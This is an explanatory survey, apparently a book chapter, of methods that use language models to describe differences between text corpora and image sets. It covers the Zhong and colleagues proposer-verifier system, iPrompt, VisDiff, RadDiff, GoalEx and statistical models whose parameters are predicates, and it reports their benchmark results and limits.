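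The verifier, the tuning and the larger model each raised the score. The last row, a check for memorisation, is for a system restricted to descriptions from the tuned model's training data. The tuned model did much better, so it was not just repeating those descriptions.

The 76% includes descriptions that the raters considered close but different, and it depends on a person picking the best of five. The top-ranked description had mostly the same meaning as a human one in only 13 of the 54 tasks, or 24%. The test also did not measure precision, since a system could score an A with one good description and four false ones. The figure is closer to recall for a single known difference.

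Zhong and colleagues never ran the tuned model without the verifier, so the table does not show how much the verifier contributes after tuning. They noticed that the tuned model sometimes wrote unrelated descriptions, repeated one from its training data, or ranted about a single text, and that the verifier helped to remove these outputs. The 2023 follow-up gives better evidence, from 300 synthetic corpus pairs that each had a planted difference and a more obvious distracting one. With GPT-4 as an untuned proposer, adding a verifier raised accuracy from 8% to 27% when the prompt included the user's goal, and from 5% to 15% when it did not. These figures are far below 76% mostly because this test required each system to commit to a single description that matched the planted difference.

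The 2022 percentages show which parts of the system helped, but they come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would succeed.

### What the system found in real datasets

In two of the 54 tasks, the two classes of SUBJ, the system's description was more accurate than the human one. SUBJ actually contrasts film reviews with plot summaries, but the human descriptions were "contains subjective opinions" and "is a more objective description of what happened". The raters gave the system a D on both tasks because its descriptions did not match these. Counting both tasks as successes would raise the best system's score from 41 tasks to 43, or 80%.

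Zhong and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, which are accidental patterns that let a classifier guess the right label without doing the intended task. They used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it. They gave the system only the second sentences, split into those that contradict the first and those that follow from it. For the contradictions, it returned "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". Other researchers had reported this pattern in 2018 and found that some models learn to predict a contradiction whenever they see a word like "not" or "never", regardless of the first sentence. The result shows that the system can find a known shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that the system would find an unknown one.

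The finding that spam messages contain more hyperlinks has a similar qualification. Zhong and colleagues admitted that their verifier was less reliable than a simple rule at detecting hyperlinks, and that the result came mostly from the proposer, which was 16 times larger. The system can therefore give the user a sensible description that it has not reliably checked.

Other comparisons involved datasets whose origins were already known. The system described SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI but made from image captions, as "describes a picture". It also compared two datasets that test whether a model can recognise paraphrases, one built from tweets and the other from questions on Quora, and described the Quora set as "contains a question". These descriptions are correct, but a person would notice the same things after reading a few examples.

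A harder test used groups of similar sentences that a clustering algorithm had formed from Wikipedia text. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each of ten groups and wrote a description of each group. He then chose the best of the system's five descriptions for the same group, and crowd workers compared his description with the chosen one on pairs of texts. The average CA was 0.80 for the system and 0.77 for the researcher. The comparison is small, and choosing the best of five descriptions favours the system, but the result suggests that the system could match a person who had read 20 sentences, at least when that person chooses among its descriptions.

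### Limits that the paper reports

Zhong and colleagues tested how well different verifiers separated the two classes when given the human description. Larger and tuned verifiers did better, but the average CA remained well below 1 for all of them. They concluded that the ranking was imperfect and that an automatic CA could not yet replace human evaluation. The system also produced some poor descriptions. For questions that ask about an entity, the best of its five was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

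Another limit is that the CA of "is offensive" can depend on who judges it, because people from different social backgrounds disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Two corpora can also differ in more ways than one short sentence can cover. Zhong and colleagues suggested combining descriptions with logical connectives such as "and", but did not implement this.

They also proposed showing the proposer more texts and giving the verifier a separate component for arithmetic. Later systems used more texts. The 2023 system put up to 25 texts from each corpus in a prompt, and the 2026 method of Pope and colleagues typically uses 20 pairs of answers from the two language models it compares. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2024) applied the proposer-verifier design to images.

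### iPrompt: descriptions that work as instructions

Later in 2022, Singh, Morris and colleagues introduced *iPrompt*, which searches for an instruction that makes a language model produce the right outputs, on the theory that such an instruction also explains the data. For example, if the inputs are pairs of numbers and the outputs are 7 for "2 5" and 4 for "3 1", a good instruction is "Add the inputs". For two corpora, the input is a text and the output is a label, such as "yes" for texts from A and "no" for texts from B.

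The method searches for the string $s$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(\text{render}(s,x^i,y^i)\right)$$

where $x^i$ is an input, $y^i$ is its output, "render" places them in a prompt together with $s$, and $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the result. This assumes that a true description helps the model more than a false one. Singh and colleagues checked the assumption on four arithmetic tasks. Models with 6 billion parameters or more were accurate only when they had the correct instruction, while smaller models failed with any instruction.

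The search repeats three steps until the score stops improving. First, the model reads some examples and proposes instructions, such as "Combine the numbers" and "Return the output". Second, the method scores the instructions and keeps the best. Third, it cuts each of these off at a random point, perhaps leaving "Combine the", and the model writes new endings. The 2022 proposer wrote all its candidates before the verifier checked any, so it had no comparable way to improve on a promising one.

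The repetition was essential. Singh and colleagues measured how high the first correct instruction ranked in the output, where 1 means it always came first and values near 0 mean it was far down the list. On arithmetic tasks, the score was 0.557 with repeated rounds and 0.075 without. The model that scored the candidates mattered more than the one that wrote them. In a separate experiment, replacing the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote candidates with a 1.3-billion-parameter one lowered the score only from 0.418 to 0.399, while the same change to the scoring model lowered it to 0.211.

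The method worked best on data that followed a simple rule. When it used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, its top instruction contained a correct keyword in 60% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 13% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that swaps individual words and tends to produce gibberish. On two collections of language tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the figures were 37% and 28%. The method also did well at comparing chemical compounds that are toxic to a biological target with compounds that are not. The top instruction mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs, while the word never appeared in a control without any data.

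Singh and colleagues also ran iPrompt on the 54 tasks from the paper by Zhong and colleagues, where it mostly failed. With the 6.7-billion-parameter model Galactica, the top instruction was correct in 4.3% of cases, compared with 5.2% when the model was simply asked to complete a prompt with examples. Many of the outputs described the labels instead of the texts, such as "text contains the phrase yes".

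The scoring rule probably explains this. It used the model's probability over its whole vocabulary, not just over the two labels. If an empty instruction such as "answer yes or no" leads the model to give each label a probability of 0.5, the instruction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69 per text. A true description might lead the model to put 0.2 on the correct label and the rest on words that are not labels, which scores ln 0.2 = −1.61. The empty instruction scores higher although it contains no information about either corpus. The verifier of Zhong and colleagues avoids this problem, because an empty description would get the same answer in both orders and score ½.

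The 4.3% is close to the 7% for untuned GPT-3 without a verifier, although the first figure comes from keyword matching and the second from human ratings of the best of five descriptions. Neither score came from a model trained to describe differences.

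## From 2023: describing differences between sets of images

The 2022 proposer and verifier handled only text, but people who compare two large sets of images have the same problem. *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images* (2018) collected descriptions of how two frames of surveillance footage differ. Comparing whole sets this way would be slow, because two sets of 1,000 images form a million pairs, and someone would still have to merge the descriptions. In 2023, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* introduced VisDiff, which kept the split between proposer and verifier but replaced the parts that read text.

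Two systems from 2022 came close. Both used models that turn images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that an image's embedding lies near that of a sentence describing it. The best known of these models is OpenAI's CLIP. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used embeddings to find groups of images on which a classifier makes systematic errors. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) compared two sets directly. It generated candidate descriptions by filling templates with the dataset's labels ("a photo of a cat with grass") and by having GPT-2 complete sentence openings. It then embedded each sentence and its negation ("without grass"), and tested whether the images of the two sets lay at different points along the direction between those two embeddings.

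On 100 pairs of sets, with an average of 66 template candidates per pair, the top-ranked candidate was correct 30% of the time. A candidate counted as correct if it contained the label of either set, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, and the score doesn't measure whether the system could distinguish which set was which.

### Captions first, then similarity

VisDiff draws 20 random images from each set, and the image-description model BLIP-2 writes a short caption for each one. GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and lists ten concepts that are more likely to be true of set A. Its prompt includes corrections for answers that would be hard to check on a single image, such as changing "More realistic images" to "realistic images". VisDiff does this three times with fresh samples, which gives up to 30 candidates.

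CLIP then compares every candidate with every image in both sets. If $e_x$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $e_h$ the embedding of description $h$, the score is their cosine similarity:

$$v(x,h)=\frac{e_x\cdot e_h}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_h\rVert}$$

VisDiff ranks the candidates by how well this similarity separates the two sets, measured by AUC. It drops any candidate whose similarities do not differ significantly between the two sets in a t-test.

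This takes little compute because CLIP embeds each image only once. With 30 candidates and two sets of 1,000 images, the ranker computes 2,030 embeddings, whereas asking a verifier a yes-or-no question about every candidate-image pair would require 60,000 answers. But cosine similarity doesn't establish whether a description is true of an image. An AUC of 0.70 for "vibrant colors" means that images in A tend to lie closer to that phrase than images in B, and it doesn't show how many images in either set are vibrant.

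### VisDiffBench

To test the system on known differences, the researchers built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one respect, and the researchers took the top 100 Bing image search results for each sentence. Easy pairs show different kinds of things, such as dogs playing in a park in one set and cats playing in a park in the other. Medium pairs differ in subtype, such as SUVs and sedans, and hard pairs differ in something subtle, such as whether men are wearing Rolex or Omega watches. The other 37 pairs contrast ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with altered versions such as sketches, toys or scenes in fog.

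Three annotators examined each pair. They agreed with the listed difference 96% of the time, but it matched one they had written themselves only 76% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how well people do at the task.

GPT-4 graded each answer as a full match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). On 200 answers, its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the average grade from four people. The correlation was 0.27 for BERTScore, the automatic measure that had barely separated the 2022 systems. An average score of 0.61 could come from full matches on 41% of the pairs and partial matches on 40%, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the system solved 61% of them.

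The table gives the score of the top-ranked description, then the best score among the top five.

| Proposer | Ranker | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading captions | CLIP | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| GPT-4V looking at images | CLIP | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5 looking at images | CLIP | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
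| BLIP-2 on subtracted embeddings | CLIP | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.85 |
| GPT-4 reading captions | Yes or no from the image | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| GPT-4 reading captions | Yes or no from the caption | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 |

The first row is VisDiff. The proposers that looked at images received all 40 in a single grid, which shrinks each picture. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave a better top answer than the caption-based proposer on the easy pairs and the ImageNet variants, and an equally good one on the medium pairs. On the hard pairs it trailed by 0.04, or two pairs out of 50. These results contradict the paper's claim that captions consistently beat the alternatives by a large margin. The researchers chose captions for their result on the hard pairs and their lower cost.

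The ranker matters less here than the verifier did for untuned GPT-3. When GPT-4's own ordering replaced the ranker, the score on the hard pairs fell from 0.61 to 0.54, although the top-five score fell further, from 0.80 to 0.68. Accuracy peaked at 20 captions per set and hardly improved after three rounds.

All these scores come from pairs of sets that are almost completely different, which is rare in practice, so the researchers also tested swapping images between A and B. When they swapped 30%, the right description fitted about 70% of A and 30% of B (a validity of 0.40), and the top-1 score on the hard pairs fell from 0.63 to 0.49. That is a modest loss, but 0.40 is still a large difference compared with the complaint about legroom, which had a validity of 0.16 by human ratings.

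### What VisDiff found

The researchers also ran VisDiff on image sets whose differences were unknown. ImageNetV2 is a 2019 collection meant to reproduce ImageNet, yet models trained on ImageNet are 11–14% less accurate on it. VisDiff's top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". People uploaded the ImageNetV2 images between 2012 and 2014 and the ImageNet images in 2010 or earlier, which supports a shift in time. The researchers conjecture that this explains the loss of accuracy.

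Researchers can compare classifiers by sorting images according to which classifier labels them correctly. For images that CLIP got right and ResNet, an older classifier, got wrong, VisDiff's output was "brands and specific product labeling", which fits earlier evidence that CLIP responds to text in pictures. For ResNet's errors in general, the output was "people interacting with objects". The researchers checked this by using a separate object detector to identify images with people. ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate on those images and 70.0% accurate on the rest.

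They then compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. VisDiff proposed differences using images generated from one set of prompts, and the researchers tested them on images from another set. "Vibrant colors" scored an AUC of 0.72 on the first set and 0.70 on the second, so the difference also held for new prompts. VisDiff also linked the newer version to pictures in frames. An edge detector found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older version's.

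Another comparison was between the most and least memorable quarters of an image collection that people had rated for memorability. The memorable images had more people, close-ups and humour, while the forgettable ones had more landscapes. When CLIP assigned each test image to the closest of 50 of these descriptions, it put 89.8% in the correct group. This is weaker evidence than the object detector's results, because CLIP had also ranked the descriptions earlier. Statistical models with sentences as parameters were applied to the same question in 2024.

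### What captions and similarity scores miss

A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and GPT-4 cannot find a difference that the captions don't mention. VisDiff failed to distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from cupcakes topped with fondant because the captions were too generic. Longer captions don't necessarily help. The score on the hard pairs fell from 0.61 to 0.51 when LLaVA-1.5's captions, which were nearly ten times as long, replaced BLIP-2's. Newer models still lose information when they caption images. *CaptionQA* (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about an image, first from the image and then from a caption alone, and found a substantial gap between the two.

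CLIP handles location poorly, so it tends to rank descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low. It probably also has trouble with counts such as "exactly three people", since a picture of four people would lie close to the same phrase in its embedding space. Small changes in wording can also change the score, and a few images with extreme similarities can favour a description that is too narrow. For example, when A showed birds in flight and B showed aeroplanes, "Images of seagulls in flight" ranked above "birds in flight".

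Photographic style is also difficult because people often have no exact word for it. "Photos taken from Instagram" could refer to the filters, the framing or the subjects. One description for Stable Diffusion was "artworks placed on stands or in frames", but inspection showed that many of the images simply had white borders. Another was "vibrant colors", and the colour difference was real but small. On the first set of prompts, average saturation was 112.6 for the newer version and 110.5 for the older one, a difference of about 2%, and a reader would probably expect more.

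Subtracting embeddings avoids the need for captions, and it did reasonably well on style, since subtracting "an image" from "clipart of an image" leaves something like "clipart". But the difference between "cat" and "dog" isn't something a model can describe after subtraction, which may be why this proposer did so badly on the medium and hard pairs.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, dropped the captions. Their system, CompCon, compares two image generators on the same prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o receives a grid with one generator's images above the other's and lists what appears more often in the top row. CLIP checks each attribute on each prompt, and a second stage searches for the kind of prompt that triggers each attribute. For example, PixArt added flames to scenes of strong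 emotion, but SDXL-Lightning did not.

Dunlap and colleagues planted 60 differences by asking one image generator for the same scene with and without an attribute. CompCon's top answer scored 0.60 and VisDiff's 0.47, while counting words in the captions scored 0.23. When the planted attribute was "venetian blinds", VisDiff answered "wooden floor" and CompCon "striped window blinds". The researchers suspect that VisDiff's captions lacked detail. However, those captions came from LLaVA-1.5, an older and smaller model than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of a weaker model.

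Chest X-rays show what happens when general-purpose models don't know the subject. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built 57 pairs of X-ray sets from differences that radiologists had approved, such as patients with and without fluid around the lung. VisDiff scored 0.02. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Top-ranked description | Best in the whole list |
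|---|---|---|
| VisDiff unchanged | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Captions from a model trained on chest X-rays | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Ranking by a CLIP-style model trained on chest X-rays | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Prompts written for radiology | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Images shown alongside the captions | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Ten best candidates fed into the next round | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Zooming in on the relevant regions | 0.47 | 0.90 |

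With better captions, the list of candidates included the right answer, but the general-purpose ranker still placed it too low. Feeding the best candidates back to the proposer, much as iPrompt had done with instructions, raised the score by another 0.12 before rounding. Zooming in added the equivalent of one pair out of 57. The final system scored only 0.23 on the 13 hardest pairs.

Shen and colleagues also used the system to audit a classifier that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray. Among images that the classifier confidently labelled as White or Asian, many of the differences were in details such as the position of a catheter's tip, which reflects hospital practice more than anatomy.

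Work on video mostly compares two recordings, not two sets. *Video Action Differencing* (2025) has a model suggest how two performances of the same action might differ, such as "the jump is higher". One method in *Anomalous Frame Detection Using VLM-Based Description Comparison for Extracting Expert-Specific Actions* (2026) captions the events in each video, then looks for events that occur in only one. For pairs of still images, *VDiff-Bench* (2026) uses multiple-choice answers instead of free descriptions. This removes the need for a model as judge, but the system no longer has to describe the differences in its own words.

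### Rare differences

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* tested newer models on driving data in September 2026. A street scene contains too many things to compare at once, so the researchers cut out one object at a time, such as a pedestrian or a car, and marked it with a red box. Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts many separate images, proposed differences, and SigLIP 2, used in place of CLIP, ranked them.

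Captions no longer had a consistent advantage. On images from web searches, the top answer scored 0.73 when the model looked at the images and 0.70 when it read captions. On objects cut from driving datasets and sorted by human labels, it scored 0.56 with images and 0.60 with captions. These scores can't be compared with VisDiff's 0.61 because the image sets and the judge are different.

Qwen3-VL could also take 100 images from each set and rank its own proposals without a separate ranker. This scored 0.64 on the web images and 0.53 on the labelled ones, and it can be much faster. But when the researchers shuffled the two sets together so that no difference remained, the model still output the original difference in 35% of cases, apparently because it detected two kinds of image and treated them as belonging to different sets. With a separate ranker, accuracy on shuffled sets fell towards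 zero, as it should.

The researchers also compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, where they had no list of right answers. They judged all eight of the top descriptions correct, although five were about construction work and would count as one finding if merged. Their evidence included the two cities' average temperatures, which make it plausible that people dress more lightly in Singapore but don't show what the pedestrians wore.

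Every version failed to find rare differences. The researchers diluted both sets with extra images chosen to resemble the originals, and accuracy held up until the extra images made up about half of each set, then dropped quickly. Many differences that matter for safety are far rarer than that. In one driving dataset, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

Part of the problem is that the proposer gets only 60 images from A, in three rounds of 20. If 1% of A has some property, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 60 images shows it. For something as rare as the ambulances, the chance is about 0.3%. The ranker can test a description of a rare property on every image, but only if the proposer has suggested it.

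## 2024: statistical models whose parameters are sentences

The proposer-verifier systems of 2022 and 2023 score each description by itself and return those with the highest scores. The results tend to include repeats, like the two findings about rude staff in the airline reviews, and these can crowd out a smaller but separate difference. Scoring descriptions separately also can't show that one difference is only a by-product of another. Researchers have since tried to choose a whole set of predicates together, so that each one is credited only with what the others don't explain.

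### Clusters that cover each text once

Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, did this for clustering, which means sorting the texts of a single corpus into groups. Their method, GoalEx, takes a corpus, a number of groups K, and a goal such as "I want to cluster based on sentiment". The proposer reads a random sample of texts along with the goal and suggests eight predicates, and the system repeats this with new samples until it has 30 to 50. The verifier then checks every predicate on every text. Finally, the system selects K predicates so that each text fits about one of them. If $m$ of the selected predicates are true of a text, that text costs

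$$f(m)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m=0\\ 0 & \text{if } m=1\\ \lambda(m-1) & \text{if } m>1\end{cases}$$

With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.5, the penalty for missing a text is twice the penalty for covering it twice. An integer linear program, a standard tool for optimising yes-or-no choices, finds a set with a low total penalty.

Suppose there are 100 reviews, K is 2, and the proposer suggests three predicates. "Mentions the staff" is true of 50 reviews, "mentions rude staff" of 30 of those 50, and "mentions the seats" of 40, including 10 that mention the staff. The two staff predicates miss 50 reviews and cover 30 twice, for a penalty of 50 + 15 = 65. "Mentions the staff" and "mentions the seats" miss 20 and cover 10 twice, for a penalty of 20 + 5 = 25, so the program selects this pair.

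Wang and colleagues tested GoalEx on corpora with known classes. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a cluster contains most of a class and little else. On news topics GoalEx scored 0.87, against 0.84 for K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to text embeddings. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia articles in 14 classes, it scored 0.71 against 0.82. GoalEx had a much larger lead when the goal was to sort by language instead of topic. On 1,024 synthetic texts that varied in topic, language and style, it scored 0.97 for language. The embeddings scored 0.25, no better than random sorting, even though their model had received the goal as an instruction. Sorting by style was harder, and GoalEx scored 0.31, or 0.45 with stronger models.

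An overly strict verifier and a selection step that discarded good candidates held back the DBpedia score. Even with the correct descriptions, the verifier, a small open model, accepted only 26% of the articles about artists and 28% of those about written works, but 99% of those about athletes. When each class was matched to the predicate that covered most of it, average coverage was 80% using all the proposals but only 62% using the selected ones. The selection program could have kept all the best matches, but its cost function only counts how many predicates cover each text, and a poor set of predicates can also cover most texts once.

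On twelve real problems with no known answer, such as sorting arguments against spanking, 66% of the texts matched at least one of the selected predicates, and 60% matched exactly one. Ordinary clustering would put every text in a group. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving a text out may be better than forcing it into a group that makes no sense.

### A distribution built from predicates

GoalEx's cost function applies only to clustering. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues defined a probability distribution that can serve as a part of many statistical models, much as the bell curve does in classical ones. It has two sets of parameters: a list of K predicates $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and a weight for each. Let $\phi_k(x)$ be 1 if the verifier judges predicate $k$ true of text $x$ and 0 if not. Then

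$$p(x\mid\phi,w)\;\propto\; e^{\,w_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+w_K\phi_K(x)}$$

where the probabilities add up to 1 over all the texts in the corpus. The distribution does not generate new texts. It only makes some existing ones more probable than others.

The paper's example uses the predicates "is in English" and "is sports-related", with weights of −5 and 3. The table applies them to an invented corpus of 1,000 texts.

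| Kind of text | Number of texts | Sum of weights | $e$ to that power | Share of total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not about sport | 600 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.3% |
| English, about sport | 200 | −2 | 0.135 | 2.3% |
| Not English, not about sport | 150 | 0 | 1 | 12.7% |
| Not English, about sport | 50 | 3 | 20.1 | 84.7% |

The 50 texts about sport in other languages make up 5% of the corpus but receive 85% of the probability. A weight of 3 makes a text about sport $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as an otherwise identical text that is not about sport. A weight of −5 makes an English text about 148 times less probable than a similar one in another language.

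### Clustering, time series and classification

Zhong and colleagues used this distribution in three models. Fitting each one means finding the predicates and weights that minimise a loss, which is lower when the model gives the observed data a higher probability.

In the clustering model, each text belongs to one cluster, and its weights are zero except for a very large one on that cluster's predicate. The distribution then becomes uniform over the texts for which the predicate is true. The loss is

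$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{x}\log p(x\mid\phi,w_x)$$

so a text in a cluster whose predicate is true of $n$ texts adds $\ln n$. A text that fits no predicate goes into a background cluster containing all $N$ texts and adds $\ln N$. A single predicate therefore lowers the loss by $n\ln(N/n)$. In a corpus of 1,000 texts, a predicate true of 100 texts saves 230, one true of 370 saves 368, and one true of 900 saves only 95. The loss thus favours predicates that are neither very rare nor true of almost everything. A duplicate saves nothing, since the texts it covers already have a cluster of the same size.

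The time-series model describes how a stream of texts changes. The weights can differ at each time $t$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid\phi,w_t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert w_t-w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes every change in the weights, so one unusual text cannot move them far. If more and more people asked a chatbot about flu symptoms, the weight on a predicate such as "asks about flu symptoms" would rise gradually.

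The classification model is the one that describes differences between corpora. Each class $c$ has its own weights $W_c$, and for texts $x_i$ with classes $y_i$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{W_{y_i}\cdot\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_c e^{W_c\cdot\phi(x_i)}}$$

This is logistic regression, as in the sparse word-count classifiers, but the inputs are the verifier's yes-or-no answers. When the two classes are A and B, it produces a short list of predicates that together distinguish the corpora.

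This loss can differ between predicates that have the same validity. For example, one predicate might be true of 15% of A and none of B, and another true of 95% of A and 80% of B. If the corpora are the same size and the model has a constant term, guessing with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.693 per text. The first predicate lowers this by 0.055 and the second by 0.027.

Fitting several predicates together can also show that one distinguishes the two sets of texts only because it correlates with another. In the invented example of the two parties' speeches, "mentions national parks" had its validity only because of geography. If the model also included a predicate for speeches from states with a lot of public land, that predicate would get a weight of 1.79 and the one about parks a weight of zero. This works only if the proposer suggests the second predicate and the verifier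 can infer from a speech where the speaker comes from. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the researcher supply such facts separately.

### Searching for sentences with gradient descent

Computers usually fit weights by gradient descent, which changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That works for $w$, but nobody can change the sentence "is sports-related" slightly. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace each predicate with a vector $\tilde\phi_k$ during part of the search. They compute an embedding $e_x$ for each text and use the dot product $\tilde\phi_k\cdot e_x$ instead of the yes-or-no answer. If sport is the best way to split the texts, the vector should end up pointing in the direction that texts about sport share. The full procedure is as follows:

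1. Set each vector to the embedding of a random text, then fit the weights and the vectors in turn, ten times.
2. For each vector, sort a sample of texts by their dot product with it. Show the sorted list to a language model and ask for predicates that are more often true of the texts near the end.
3. Have the verifier check these candidates, and keep the five whose answers correlate best with the dot products. The best of them becomes the predicate.
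4. Find the least useful predicate, which is the one whose removal raises the loss least.
5. Fit a new vector in its place while keeping the other predicates fixed, and turn it into five candidates as before. Keep whichever gives the lowest loss, including the old predicate if none of them beats it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, ten times in the main experiments.

The 2022 system also used a fitted model, a classifier, to choose the texts that GPT-3 read, but it did this once for all sixty candidates. Here the vector in step 5 is fitted to what the other predicates have not explained, so the language model reads a different selection of texts in each round. The vectors are used only in the search, and the final model uses the verifier's answers.

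### How often it recovered known predicates

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the right predicates. For clustering, they sampled 2,048 texts from each of five datasets with 4 to 21 topics. For classification, they used 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language, such as sports articles about Japan in English. For time series, they made the share of articles with each property rise and fall over 2,048 steps. The language models were small by current standards, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer. The table gives average F1 scores.

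| Method | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting for K predicates | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| No refinement (steps 1 to 3 only) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| No vectors (five candidates at random) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GoalEx | 0.62 | – | – |

Both the vectors and the repeated refinement improved the scores on every task. Replacing the embeddings with plain word indicators, which contain no information about which texts are similar, lowered the clustering score to 0.50. Shuffling the order of the texts lowered the time-series score to 0.47, so the model did use the order. K-means scored 0.65 on the same clustering data, so the full method lost almost nothing by having to describe its clusters in words. Topic models did much worse.

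The 2024 method's lead over GoalEx is small and comes mostly from one dataset of congressional bills (0.45 against 0.33). On DBpedia, GoalEx scored higher, 0.75 against 0.68. The comparison slightly favours GoalEx, because its settings varied by dataset while the 2024 method's stayed the same. The 2024 method's main advantage is that it also works for time series and classification.

Zhong and colleagues also measured surface similarity, for which GPT-4 compares a learned predicate with the right one and gives 1 if they have a similar meaning, 0.5 if they are related and 0 if they are not. F1 instead depends on which texts the predicates are true of, so the two scores can disagree. On DBpedia, the method learned "sports" where the right answer was "athlete", and "music" where it was "artist". GPT-4 gave both a 0.5, but "sports" had an F1 of 0.98 and "music" had 0.37. Almost every DBpedia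 article about sport is probably about an athlete, whereas many artists are not musicians.

The method also learned "a specific species of plant or animal" for two separate classes, plants and animals. Such a predicate matches every text in both classes, so for each class its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. This gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, close to the actual scores of 0.68 and 0.65.

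Surface similarity and F1 can even rank two methods in opposite orders. On news topics, plain prompting had a surface similarity of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.43, while the version without refinement had 0.57 and 0.72. Neither score is enough alone, because a high F1 may hold only for the corpus at hand, as with "sports" for "athlete", and a predicate can sound right without being true of the right texts.

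### Applications and costs

In an early application, Zhong and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3-70B with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The two models had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, and the researchers wanted to know whether the ratings hid differences. Corpus A was the set of user questions on which people preferred Llama's answer, and corpus B was the rest. With K set to 3, the fitted statistical model showed that Llama did better when the question "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The site's maintainers had reached the same conclusion by hand. The method applies to any pair of language models, but it describes only the questions on which each model wins, not how the answers differ.

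The classification model was also used to study why people remember some images and not others, a question VisDiff had examined. Using image captions, it linked "portrays a sense of tranquility" to forgettable images and "highlights specific emotions or expressions" to memorable ones, which fits earlier manual analysis.

For the time-series model, Zhong and colleagues simulated a social platform whose recommendations drove liberal users away, so that the promoted posts became more conservative, more political and less engaging. The fitted predicates showed a rise in posts that express "patriotic sentiments" or champion specific policies, and a fall in posts that ask the audience a question. They say that these predicates recover the trends exactly. That seems too strong, since patriotism and conservatism differ, but the predicates would give a reader the right general idea.

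The verifier accounts for most of the cost. To sort 1,024 ChatGPT conversations into categories, the method tried about 100 predicates, which took about 100,000 calls to a language model. The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the verifier because it was the cheapest model they trusted with detailed predicates. All the applications to real data cost no more than $50 in total, but rate limits forced the researchers to use small samples.

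The learned predicates are often redundant. In the ChatGPT categories, requests for fictional dialogue appeared under both writing screenplays and editing text, and summarising a document was misplaced as a subcategory of asking for feedback. An exact duplicate does not reduce the clustering loss, but the verifier gives slightly different answers for two similar predicates, so each may reduce the loss a little. Zhong and colleagues suggest having a language model remove predicates that mean the same thing, or penalising overlap more heavily. They acknowledge that they judged these results only by eye, so it is unclear how useful the results would be to someone analysing a corpus.

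### Concept bottleneck models

The classification model is a concept bottleneck model. Such models first determine whether each of several concepts is present in an input and then predict a label from those answers alone, usually with a linear formula, so people can see what each prediction depends on. Experts originally had to choose the concepts and mark them in the training data. For images, *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write the concepts and used CLIP to match them to pictures.

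Researchers usually judge such models by how accurately they predict the label. Zhong and colleagues point out that this assumes the model applies a concept as a person would. A model can predict well from concepts it misapplies, which is harmless if the user wants predictions but misleading if she wants a description.

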